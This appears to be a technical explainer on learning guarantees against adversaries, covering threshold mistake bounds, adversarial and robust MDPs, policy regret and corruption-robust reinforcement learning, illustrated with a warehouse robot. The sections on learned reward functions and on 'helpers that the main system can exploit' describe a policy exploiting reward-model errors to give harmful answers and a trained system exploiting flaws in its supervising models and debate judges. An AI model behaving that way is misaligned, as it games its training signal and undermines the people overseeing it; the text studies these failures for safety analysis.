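Suppose the warehouse robot tips over in a turn if its load weighs θ kilograms or more, where θ is an unknown number between 0 and 100. Before each delivery the agent predicts whether the load will tip the robot, and afterwards it learns whether it was right. Each possible θ gives a different rule for sorting loads into "safe" and "tips", and together these rules form the class of threshold functions.

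If the loads arrive i.i.d., the agent can do well enough by predicting "tips" for any load at least as heavy as the lightest one that has tipped so far, and "safe" for everything else. It can be wrong only about loads between θ and that lightest one. Its error rate exceeds ε after n loads only if all n fell outside a band of weights just above θ that contains a fraction ε of all loads, which has probability at most (1−ε)ⁿ. This is the same calculation as for a clean test record, so the 3/n rule applies to any distribution of weights, as long as it doesn't change.

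The general theory uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) defines it as the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A threshold can label one load either way, by lying above or below it. But no threshold labels the lighter of two loads as tipping and the heavier one as safe, so the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. Up to a constant factor, the VC dimension determines how many i.i.d. examples a learner needs to reach a given error rate and confidence level.

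Now an adversary chooses the loads, starting with 50 kilograms. If the agent predicts "safe", the load tips, so θ is at most 50. If the agent predicts "tips", the load is safe, so θ is above 50. Either way the agent is wrong, half of the interval remains, and the adversary sends the midpoint of that half next. After 20 rounds the agent has made 20 mistakes, and θ could still be anywhere in an interval about a tenth of a gram wide. The adversary can continue forever, because every interval of real numbers has a midpoint.

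If the agent's method is deterministic, the adversary can simulate the whole game beforehand and pick a θ that fits, so it doesn't have to settle θ as it goes along, which nobody can do to a real robot. An attacker who knows the true θ can do as well by sending loads that fall between θ and the agent's current estimate. Randomising the predictions helps only partly. An adversary that can't foresee the agent's random choices can still pick the answer the agent is less likely to give, so the agent is wrong at least half the time on average.

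The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the number of mistakes that the best possible learner makes on the worst possible sequence, provided that some rule in the class fits all the answers. It is never smaller than the VC dimension and can be far larger. It is infinite for thresholds on the real line, so no learner has a finite limit on its mistakes for that class.

That theorem requires unlimited precision, which scales don't have. If loads and thresholds come in whole grams, there are about 100,000 possible thresholds. An agent that always predicts from the middle of the remaining range eliminates at least half of the candidates with each mistake, so it makes at most 16 mistakes, whatever the attacker does, though 16 accidents may still be too many. With the crude method, if θ is 40 kilograms, an attacker can start at 100 kilograms and send a load one gram lighter each time, making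 the robot tip over about 60,000 times in a row. A test on i.i.d. loads would hardly distinguish the two methods.

### Which part of the task the adversary controls

An agent in an MDP can lose more from a wrong action, because the action can also lead to a worse state. How strong a guarantee is possible depends on whether the adversary controls the rewards, the transition law, or both.

*Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) lets an adversary change the rewards at every step but keeps the transition law fixed and known. Its method runs a separate copy of an online-learning algorithm in each state, which gradually favours the actions that have led to high rewards from that state. The regret against the best fixed policy grows only as √T over T steps. The bound depends on the number of actions and on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades, but not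 on the number of states. If we ignore those factors, the average regret is 0.1 per step after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

Fixed transitions make this possible because the agent can work out afterwards what every policy would have earned, including policies it never tried. If customers change which deliveries they value but the warehouse map stays the same, the robot can calculate at the end of the day how much reward each route would have earned. But like any regret bound, this one does not protect against an adversary who makes every route equally bad.

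*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) lets the adversary choose both the transition probabilities and the losses. Regret of order √T is still possible against a chosen set of comparison policies, provided that the influence of past states fades quickly enough. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but computing time is a problem because the algorithm has to keep track of every policy in the set. A task with 100 states and two actions already has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰.

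Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also gave a reason to think that no efficient algorithm can achieve low regret on a route-finding task in which the adversary chooses a new road network and new costs for every episode. Such an algorithm would also efficiently solve learning parity with noise, a problem in which the learner must find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. The learner sees random strings, each labeled by whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even, but some of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that nobody can solve this problem efficiently.

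If that assumption is right, the theorem rules out an efficient method that works for every sequence of networks and costs. Efficient algorithms do exist for the easier cases where only the network or only the costs are adversarial and the other is random. Another efficient algorithm has regret proportional to the number of different networks, which is useful if the adversary has only a few.

### A lock with a billion combinations

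Unlimited computing power doesn't help an agent that lacks information. Suppose the robot passes 30 junctions on every delivery and turns left or right at each. An opponent has secretly chosen a sequence of 30 turns, and the delivery succeeds only if the robot follows it exactly. There are 2³⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.07 billion. At one delivery per second, trying them one by one would take 17 years on average.

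If the robot noticed each wrong turn at once, it could learn the sequence turn by turn with at most 30 failures. The opponent prevents this by hiding the robot's progress. After each turn the robot sees a red or a blue light, and for every episode the opponent secretly picks at random which colour means "on course" at each junction. The robot therefore sees red and blue equally often whatever it does, and it learns nothing until the end of the delivery. A fixed policy that ignores the lights and makes the right 30 turns succeeds every time. Compared with that policy, the robot loses a full delivery in nearly every episode until it happens on the sequence.

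Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved a lower bound of this kind in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*. A Markov game is an MDP with several players, whose combined actions determine the next state. If the agent cannot see its opponent's actions, there are games with H steps in which its regret after T episodes is at least a constant times

min( √(2ᴴ·T), T ).

With H = 30, T is the smaller term for roughly the first billion episodes. By this measure, the agent may learn almost nothing useful during those episodes.

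*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) extended the result. Earlier hardness results either concerned only computing time or covered only certain algorithms, and this paper's result has neither limitation. If the opponent never reveals its policy, learning can take exponentially long, even when the opponent switches among a small set of policies and the agent is compared with a small set. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, the agent can achieve regret of order √T as long as at least one of the sets is small. When both are large, there is again an exponential lower bound.

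These theorems rule out learning to do as well as the best response to an arbitrary opponent, but an agent can still learn to play safely. Tian and colleagues also give an algorithm that competes with the minimax value, which is the reward that an optimal cautious policy secures against any opponent. Its total shortfall over T episodes grows as T^(2/3), so after a million episodes it averages about 1 percent per episode, again ignoring constants. In rock-paper-scissors, such an agent learns to break even against someone who always plays rock, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will learn to play paper.

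For safety, reaching the minimax target may be enough. If the reward measures safety and some policy keeps people safe against every opponent, an agent can learn to do nearly as well as that policy. But in the lock example, an opponent who keeps changing the sequence can hold any policy to a success rate of about one in a billion, so the robot meets the minimax target even though it fails almost every delivery.

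### Opponents that remember

Ordinary regret holds the past fixed. It compares the agent's reward with what another policy would have earned against the same sequence of rewards or opponents' policies. An adaptive attacker would have reacted differently to that other policy, so the comparison can be misleading. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) addressed this in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* by defining policy regret. Let the reward in round t, rₜ, depend on all of the agent's actions up to then, a₁ to aₜ. The policy regret is

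max over a of Σ rₜ(a, …, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

The comparison is now with the rewards the agent would have received if it had played *a* from the beginning and the adversary had responded to that.

Ordinary regret can stay at zero while policy regret grows with every round after the first. Suppose the robot delivers to a dock with two gates, and the first delivery earns nothing at either. If the robot goes to the north gate first, the dock's owner turns away every later delivery at both gates. If it goes to the south gate first, every later delivery earns 1. A robot that starts at the north gate therefore never earns anything. Its ordinary regret is zero, because the other gate would also have earned nothing in each round. Its policy regret after T rounds is T − 1, because always using the south gate would have earned 1 in every round but the first.

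Arora and colleagues use this idea to prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against an adversary with unlimited memory. The adversary identifies the first action the agent is more likely to take and, if the agent takes it, punishes the agent in every later round, whatever it has learned since. With two gates, the agent takes that action at least half the time, so its expected policy regret is at least (T − 1)/2.

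The result no longer applies if the adversary sets rewards based only on the agent's last few actions. The agent can then repeat one action for a long block, so that most rewards in the block match what it would earn by always playing that action. Arora and colleagues used such blocks to turn an algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T into one with policy regret of order T^(2/3). To rely on this bound, a developer needs evidence that the attacker's memory is short or that the agent's early mistakes can be undone.

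Christiano's low-stakes bound does count such lasting effects. But by that count, the robot loses T − 1 on its first visit to the wrong gate, so the situation isn't low-stakes and the bound doesn't help.

### When training finds the errors

Reinforcement learning can produce a similar distribution shift without an outside adversary, because it searches for whatever behaviour scores highest. Developers often cannot write down a reward for what they want, so they train a reward model on examples of human judgement and then train a policy to maximise that model's score. The finished policy produces a different distribution of behaviour from the one the reward model learned from.

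Lukas Fluri and colleagues analysed this step in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025). Let D be the distribution of state-action pairs in the training data. The error of a reward model is its average error on D, as a fraction of the range of the true reward. A policy is then chosen to maximise the learned reward, and its regret under the true reward runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Fluri and colleagues call D safe, for a given error bound η and regret limit L, if every reward model with an error of at most η leads to a policy with regret below L.

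Their main negative result for unrestricted optimisation is that D is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits have a total probability below η in the training data.

The proof constructs a reward model that is exactly right everywhere except on the pairs that the bad policy visits, all of which it gives the highest possible reward. Its average error is below η because those pairs have total probability below η in the data and no error is larger than the range of R. But under this model the bad policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can score higher.

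Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that is asked for help with building a bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that a refusal has a true reward of 1 and any harmful answer has a true reward of 0. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space make up 1 in 100,000 training examples. The reward model gives these answers a 2 and scores all others correctly, so its average error is only 0.00002. But the policy that maximises its score always gives a harmful answer in this style, and has a regret of 1. A tester who drew 10,000 new answers from the same distribution would have a 90 percent chance of seeing none in this style.

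Better coverage helps in principle. If D gives every state-action pair some positive probability, then a small enough η makes it safe. Fluri and colleagues prove that it is sufficient to have

η < (1−γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · p · L.

Here γ is the discount rate, which sets how much future rewards count, J is a policy's total discounted reward, and p is the probability of the rarest pair in D. The product of the factors before p never exceeds 1/√2. If the rarest pair has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the limit on regret is 0.1, the average error must be below one in a million. A language model has so many possible answers that its p is far smaller than that of this example. The bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible, so no proof could relax it much.

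In some tasks, no training distribution D is safe. Suppose η is 0.1 percent and there are more than a thousand bad policies that share no state-action pairs. Their probabilities in D cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one policy has a probability below 0.1 percent, and the reward model can be wrong about it. Fluri and colleagues think this may apply to chatbots, because a harmful answer can be written in many styles.

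Developers usually limit the optimisation by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy, such as the model before this stage of training. With this penalty and full coverage, a small enough error guarantees that the new policy has less regret than the reference, provided that the reference isn't already optimal for the penalised true reward. This guarantees little if the reference behaves badly. A weaker form of the negative result also holds, which requires the data to give the worst policy an even smaller probability, by an amount that depends on the task and the penalty. A reward model can then still overrate that policy by enough to outweigh the penalty.

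These theorems show that low average error alone doesn't guarantee low regret. They don't give the probability that training will produce a reward model with low error but high regret, because Fluri and colleagues treat the learning procedure as a black box. Neural networks often do better than worst-case analysis suggests, and Fluri and colleagues offer their results as only weak evidence that current techniques are too immature for high-stakes use. Developers can also sample the new policy's answers, have people judge them and retrain the reward model. The new data then matches the policy's current distribution of answers, until the next round of optimisation changes it.

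### Helpers that the main system can exploit

FAR.AI (2023), a research nonprofit, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that training tends to find such unlucky errors in practice. Most proposals for aligning a powerful AI system use other models to score, check or supervise it. If one of these models provides the training signal, training also rewards the system for exploiting that model's flaws. The attacker may simply be the optimisation process, which needs no intention to deceive.

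FAR.AI rates the danger by how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how strong its incentive is to do so. The methods it rates as high risk include reinforcement learning on a learned reward and debate, which is the method in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues. FAR.AI accepts that debate and similar methods can protect human judges from being tricked, but not when an input fools both the human and the supervising model. This matters for the residual error rate ε′ in the sketch, because training a debater to win rewards it for finding questions that the judge gets wrong.

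Imitation learning gets a lower rating because it rewards the system for matching human examples, and the closest it can come to cheating is copying them too closely. Tools that only inspect a finished model also fare better, but they still put some pressure on training if developers use their results to decide which runs to stop or adjust.

The ratings are FAR.AI's subjective judgements. The argument shows that the main system has an incentive to exploit flaws in its helpers, but not how often training succeeds in exploiting them. People can correct a reward model during training, but FAR.AI warns that the main system may find flaws faster than they can fix them. FAR.AI sees most promise in methods that would tolerate flawed helpers, because a decade of work on removing the flaws had made only modest progress.

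### Can mistake bounds predict safe behaviour?

The Littlestone dimension gives the best possible limit on mistakes against an adversary, so calculating it for a model's safe behaviour would be useful. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that nobody can do this efficiently, even approximately, and that this difficulty also hinders attackers.

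Spelda and Stritecky treat a language model's answer as a series of predictions. For each token, a word or piece of one, the model predicts whether it belongs to the safest available response to a forbidden request. The safe responses form a class, and its Littlestone dimension is the lowest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee. Their theorem covers users who can reach the model only through prompts. These users may ask whether a given token occurs in a given safe response, but they don't know the responses. Spelda and Stritecky call the result "safety symmetry" because honest and malicious users face the same calculation.

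The argument depends on theorems that the Littlestone dimension is hard to approximate, and part of that support no longer holds. Spelda and Stritecky rely mainly on *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (Manurangsi and Rubinstein, 2017), which assumes a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time for n variables and some constant c above zero.

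ETH is false. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had posted a proof, with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that Anthropic had released its own. OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^O(n·log log n/√log n), up to a polynomial factor, and this exponent is eventually smaller than cn for every constant c > 0. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a self-contained, elementary 18-page proof (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). The randomised version of ETH is also false, because a randomised algorithm is allowed to use no randomness. So is Gap-ETH, which asserts that even an approximate version of 3-SAT is hard, because an exact algorithm solves that version as well.

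Manurangsi later proved stronger results from several different assumptions, some of which survive the refutation. The planted clique hypothesis is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether someone has hidden a large group of points, all connected to each other, in a random network. A stronger version, the "strongish" hypothesis, also rules out somewhat slower algorithms. In the table, n is the size of the class when written out as a grid of inputs and rules.

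| Assumption | What follows for approximating the Littlestone dimension | Effect of the new 3-SAT algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised ETH | Some factor slightly above 1 is out of reach in time n^(log^(1−o(1)) n) (Manurangsi and Rubinstein) | Assumption refuted |
| ETH or Gap-ETH | Factors below roughly log n are out of reach in polynomial time (Manurangsi) | Assumptions refuted |
| Planted clique | Every constant factor is out of reach in polynomial time (Manurangsi) | Not refuted by it |
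| Strongish planted clique | Factors below order log n are out of reach in polynomial time (Manurangsi) | Not refuted by it |

Fortnow stresses that conclusions drawn from a refuted assumption can still be true. The new 3-SAT algorithm also doesn't provide a fast way to calculate the Littlestone dimension, because the reductions turn 3-SAT problems into questions about the dimension, not the reverse. The other hardness results for agents don't depend on ETH. The lower bounds of Tian, Liu, Arora and their colleagues concern missing information, and Fluri and colleagues need no assumption about computing time. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues assume only that learning parity with noise takes more than polynomial time. The new algorithm doesn't refute that assumption, because it is still much slower than polynomial.

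Spelda and Stritecky could therefore base the first half of their claim, that safe behaviour is hard to predict, on the planted clique hypothesis instead. The second half, about attackers, is harder to repair because it uses Manurangsi and Rubinstein's construction to hide the safe responses, and Manurangsi remarks that this construction doesn't seem to work with planted clique assumptions.

The claim is weaker than it sounds, even if its assumptions hold. The Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules in it, so counting a million safe responses is enough to show that their dimension is at most 19. The theorems rule out an efficient way to get a much better estimate for every class, but a particular model's safe responses may form a class whose dimension is easy to estimate. The dimension also describes the best possible learner, so a real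 language model may make many more mistakes.

Spelda and Stritecky don't measure the Littlestone dimension in their demonstrations either. They count the tokens in an answer and use this number as the mistake bound, which gives 54 for one GPT-4o answer. A class with a dimension of 54 would need at least 2⁵⁴ different safe responses, or about 18 quadrillion.

An attacker does not need to know the dimension, just as Gilmer and colleagues fooled a hardened classifier with random lines without knowing anything about the model. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible, and they got a wrong answer from GPT-4o themselves by putting a false hint in the prompt. They also recognise that poisoned training data destroys the symmetry, because the attacker who planted a backdoor knows the trigger while the auditors have to search for it.

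## Proofs that hold when the attacker's power is limited

The lower bounds for hidden opponents and changing road networks assume an attacker who can rewrite the agent's task in every episode. Few attackers can do that. A saboteur may get into the warehouse on only a few nights, or be able to wet the floor but not move the walls. Theorists have proved guarantees against attackers who can only corrupt a limited number of episodes, shift the transition law by a limited amount, alter observations slightly, or aim their choices roughly. A safety case that uses one of these guarantees needs separate evidence that the limit holds, because the theorem assumes it.

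### A limit on how many episodes are corrupted

Suppose an attacker blocks the robot's best route during its first few deliveries. A learner that chooses routes by their average past results will rate that route as bad and stop using it, so it never gets data showing that the blockage has gone. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a failure of the i.i.d. assumption. Standard methods rely on the early episodes for exploration, so a few outliers in those episodes can harm the learner's choices long afterwards.

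Lykouris and colleagues keep most episodes i.i.d. and let an adversary choose the rewards and transitions in C others. For agents that see only the outcomes of their own actions, they proved the first useful regret bound that tolerates any departure from i.i.d. transitions. If we ignore everything except C and the number of episodes T, it is (1+C)√T + C². Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, improved this to

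√T + C,

up to logarithms and factors that depend on the task. Their C adds up, over all episodes, the largest change that the attacker makes to the rewards and transition probabilities at any state and action. Many slight changes can therefore use up as much of the budget as a few drastic ones.

With rewards between 0 and 1 per episode, the total shortfall over a million episodes can't exceed a million. The table again ignores constants.

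| Corruption budget C | Bound (1+C)√T + C² | Bound √T + C | Average shortfall per episode under √T + C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 111,000 | 1,100 | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | above a million | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | above a million | 101,000 | 10.1% |

Under the newer bound, an attack budget of 100 adds little to the agent's shortfall, but a budget of 100,000 accounts for nearly all of it. No algorithm can avoid a shortfall of order C in the worst case, because an attacker with a budget of C can make the first C episodes uninformative, and the agent can only guess during them.

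If the learner knows C, the fix is fairly simple. For each state and action, the learner keeps an interval of plausible transition probabilities, which narrows roughly as 1/√m after m visits. Corruption can shift the average by at most about C/m, so *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) widens the interval by a term of that order. With C = 100 and m = 10,000, both terms are about 1 percent. The wider interval keeps the learner from ruling out the blocked route before honest visits outweigh the corrupted ones. Over all visits, the 1/√m terms add up to order √T and the C/m terms to C times a logarithm.

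Wei and colleagues note that C is rarely known in practice. Their method runs several copies of a learner, each built for a different budget, and picks one at random for each episode. With a million episodes, a copy that tolerates a budget of about 1,000 runs roughly half the time, one that tolerates 2,000 runs a quarter of the time, and one that tolerates 4,000 runs an eighth of the time. The attacker can't predict which copy will run, so each copy is exposed to only its share of the corruption. If the true budget is 4,000, the copy built for that budget is exposed to about 500. When a copy built for a smaller budget collects clearly less reward than one built for a larger budget, the method treats the smaller budget as too low and drops that copy.

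### When the learner must know the budget

Wei and colleagues' method works because their attacker commits to the changes for an episode before the agent acts, and because C includes changes to actions that the agent never takes. An attacker is much harder to resist if it sees the action first and only the rewards it falsifies count toward C.

Suppose the robot chooses between two gates a million times. The north gate always gives a reward of 0.5. The south gate always gives 0 or always gives 1, and the robot doesn't know which. If it gives 0, a robot with a regret of at most 1,000 can try it no more than 2,000 times. If it gives 1, the attacker can change the reward to 0 whenever the robot tries it. The robot then sees the same rewards as in the first case, gives up on the south gate, and loses about 499,000 in total. The attacker has falsified at most 2,000 rewards. Wei and colleagues would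 count this as a budget of about a million, because the attacker had to be ready to falsify the south gate's reward in every round.

Choosing between gates is a bandit problem, which is an MDP with a single state. In a linear bandit, an action's reward is a weighted sum of d features. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) explains that a learner for this problem doesn't need to know the attacker's budget C if the budget covers corruption of all actions. If the budget covers only the action taken, no learner can achieve a regret bound that is linear in C for every C at once. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) shows that an algorithm's regret can become linear in the number of rounds, T, once C exceeds its clean regret (its regret without corruption) divided by d. For a clean regret of d√T over a million rounds, that threshold is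 a C of about 1,000.

A learner that knows C can keep its regret low even against an attacker who sees each action. Kim, Lee and Yun (2026), in *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits*, prove a bound whose corruption term is linear in C for a family of nonlinear rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) achieves regret of d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors, when the uncorrupted rewards are also adversarial.

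### What the corruption bounds leave out

The constants in these bounds can be very large. The main theorem of Jin and colleagues multiplies C by L·S⁴·A, where L is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. For 5 steps, 10 states and 2 actions, this factor is 100,000. The loss over a million such episodes can't exceed five million, so the bound is useless once C reaches 50. However, the theorem holds even if an attacker changes the losses arbitrarily in every episode, because C counts only changes to the transition law. Wei and colleagues start from a learner whose bound multiplies C by only S·A, which is 20 here, and by a factor that depends on episode length.

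If the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear margin, the first term can shrink from √T to a quantity U that grows only logarithmically with T. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound of the form U + √(UC) plus lower-order terms for such tasks.

Wei and colleagues measure regret by how the agent's policies would perform in the uncorrupted task, so it doesn't count accidents that the attacker causes directly in corrupted episodes. If the reward measures accidents, the √T term alone allows about a thousand more accidents than the best policy would have, even without an attacker.

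An attacker who uses a larger budget than expected weakens the guarantee gradually, but a permanent weak point uses up any budget. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, point out that a large change at a single state in every episode makes the usual corruption bounds grow in proportion to the number of episodes. They limit the attacker differently, by giving it complete control over the transitions at Λ fixed steps of each episode and none at the others. If those steps are consecutive, their bound for K episodes of H steps is

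H·√(K·(SA)^(Λ+1)),

up to logarithms. With a million episodes of 30 steps, 10 states and 2 actions, this is 2 percent of the largest possible loss for one adversarial step, 9 percent for two and 40 percent for three. With four, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. The learner needs to know which steps are vulnerable, although Schlisselberg and colleagues also give a slower method that doesn't.

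### Can anyone check how much is corrupted?

The agent can't determine C from its data. In the model of Kim and colleagues, the learner sees neither the true reward nor whether the reported one is corrupted. In Wei and colleagues' method, if a copy with a low guess falls far behind the others, the corruption has very probably exceeded that guess. But if no copy falls behind, the corruption may still be large, because the attacker may have affected all of them alike.

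A credible limit therefore has to come from control over the data's sources. Λ is easier to defend than C because a developer can list the steps at which outsiders can access the system. A developer can also limit the number of dishonest sources. In *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study a central server that learns from m agents, some of which send arbitrary false reports and may collude. Their theorem for online learning holds when the fraction of dishonest agents is at most (1 − 1/m)/3, which allows up to 9 dishonest robots in a fleet of 30. An operator can count and inspect the robots, but one flaw in their shared software could give an attacker control of all 30.

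Even when an attacker stays within the assumed limit, the attack can cause damage that more data won't repair. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a fixed dataset in which an attacker has altered a fraction ε of the records. The attacker can make two different tasks produce identical data, so any learner must have a shortfall of order H·S·A·ε on one of them. For H = 10 steps, S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and ε = 0.1 percent, the shortfall is 0.4 out of a maximum reward of 10, ignoring constants. Language models learn from human preferences in a similar way. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) cites earlier methods whose error is of order √ε when the data cover only part of the possible behaviour, so corrupting 1 percent of the data could cause an error of order 10 percent.

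### A limit on how far transitions may move

A robust MDP replaces the single transition law with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every law that the attacker may impose. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst case,

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P),

where R(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π under law P, discounted at rate γ.

Suppose the short route to the dock has one crossing, where the robot slips 1 percent of the time, and the long route has two, where it slips 2 percent of the time at each. Without an attacker, the short route is safer, with a 1 percent chance of an accident against about 4 percent. But an attacker could raise the slip rate to 6 percent on the short route, and only to 2.5 percent at each crossing on the long one. The worst-case chance of an accident is then 6 percent on the short route and about 4.9 percent on the long one, so the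 robust policy takes the long route.

Finding such policies is practical only if the set 𝒫 has the right structure. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the main condition, s-rectangularity, which requires 𝒫 to be a product of separate sets 𝒫ₛ, one for each state s, so that the attacker's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another.

The proof turns the attacker into the agent of a second MDP. This MDP has the same states, the attacker's actions are the permitted transition laws, and its reward is the negative of the original agent's. The attacker can minimise separately in each state, so the worst-case value v of a fixed policy π satisfies

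v(s) = min over Pₛ in 𝒫ₛ of Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ Pₛ(s′|a)·[r(s,a,s′) + γ·v(s′)].

A program can start from any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it at least a hundredfold.

Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general. In Grand-Clément's proof, the agent has no choices and earns a reward only at its home location. The attacker wants to keep the agent away for as long as possible, under a constraint that links the states. The longest absence the attacker can guarantee comes from a tour that visits every other location once before returning. Calculating the worst case therefore reveals whether a network contains such a tour, and deciding that is a classic NP-hard problem.

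Rectangularity also limits what adaptive attackers can gain. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the attacker sees each action and can then pick a new transition law based on everything that has happened so far. For discounted rewards, this attacker can do no more damage than one who fixes a single worst response to each state and action in advance. The guarantee therefore holds even when transitions are neither independent nor identically distributed, provided that the transition law at every step stays inside the uncertainty set.

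Asadi and colleagues give an algorithm that computes exact answers. For a fixed discount factor, its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the size of the task. It works for sets that limit either the sum of the changes in the probabilities or the largest single change. If the set limits the Euclidean distance instead, finding an exact answer is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, a problem whose complexity has been open since 1976. Approximate answers are still easy to compute in that case.

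If the attacker has to commit before seeing the agent's action, the agent may need to randomise to act optimally (*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, 2026). The same is true in rock-paper-scissors.

Real uncertainty often isn't rectangular. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points to shared parameters and hidden factors that affect many states at once. Floor friction is one such factor. Suppose a robot has a 10 percent chance of slipping on a ramp if friction is low, and a 10 percent chance of tipping in a turn if friction is high. An attacker who sets one friction level for the whole floor can cause an accident in at most 10 percent of deliveries. A rectangular set lets the attacker choose low friction on the ramp and high friction in the turn, which raises the accident rate to 19 percent. A developer can still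 use the smallest rectangular set that contains the real one, and the guarantee will be valid but pessimistic.

Developers usually build the set from data. Grand-Clément shows that if the set contains the true law with 95 percent probability, the robust policy achieves its guaranteed value with at least 95 percent probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one slip rate to within a percentage point takes about 18,400 crossings. But this reasoning assumes that the data come from one fixed law that still applies in use, and that assumption fails if an attacker oils the floor after the measurements.

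Engineers can check the assumed limit on an attacker's power for many physical attacks, because they can measure how slippery an oiled floor gets or how hard a person can push. A limit on what a human or AI opponent will do is much harder to justify, because the opponent's future behaviour has no measured range.

An attacker who slightly exceeds the permitted limit does limited harm. If the true distribution always stays within η of a permitted one, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event, the chance of an accident in H steps rises by at most Hη. For 10 steps and an η of 1 percent, that is 10 percentage points. If the attacker exceeds the limit by a lot, the robust policy can be less safe than the alternative. For example, if the attacker raises the slip rate to 10 percent at each crossing of the long route, the robust policy has an accident in 19 percent of deliveries,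 compared with 6 percent on the short route.

### A limit on how far each observation may be altered

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the state-adversarial MDP, a model of attacks on observations, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the true state is s, the attacker can show the agent only a false state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), such as all positions within 5 centimetres of the real one.

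For a fixed policy, the worst attack is the solution to a second MDP in which the attacker's actions are the false readings. Finding the agent's best policy is harder than in an ordinary MDP. Zhang and colleagues show that there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, and that a randomised policy can beat every deterministic one.

They also bound the damage to a fixed policy. The loss in value is at most

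2·[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]·R_max·D,

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value and D is the most that a permitted alteration can change the policy's action probabilities, in total variation. The idea is that an attacker who can barely change what the agent does can barely change what happens. But with γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is about 19,800 times R_max, while no two policies can differ in value by more than 200 times R_max. The bound is therefore useful only if alterations change the action probabilities by less than about 1 percent.

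Randomised smoothing offers another route to a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed the standard version for images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel, and takes the most common label. If the right label has probability p under this noise, then after an alteration of Euclidean length B it still has probability at least

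Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The alteration only moves the centre of the noise by B. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, identifies the event whose probability such a shift reduces the most, and this gives the formula.

This proof holds only if the attacker chooses the alteration before the noise is drawn. During an episode, however, the attacker can see how the robot reacts to the first noisy observation before choosing how to alter the second. It might, for example, attack only when the early noise has already pushed the robot towards a shelf. The alterations then depend on the noise, so the sequence of observations no longer follows a Gaussian distribution with a shifted centre.

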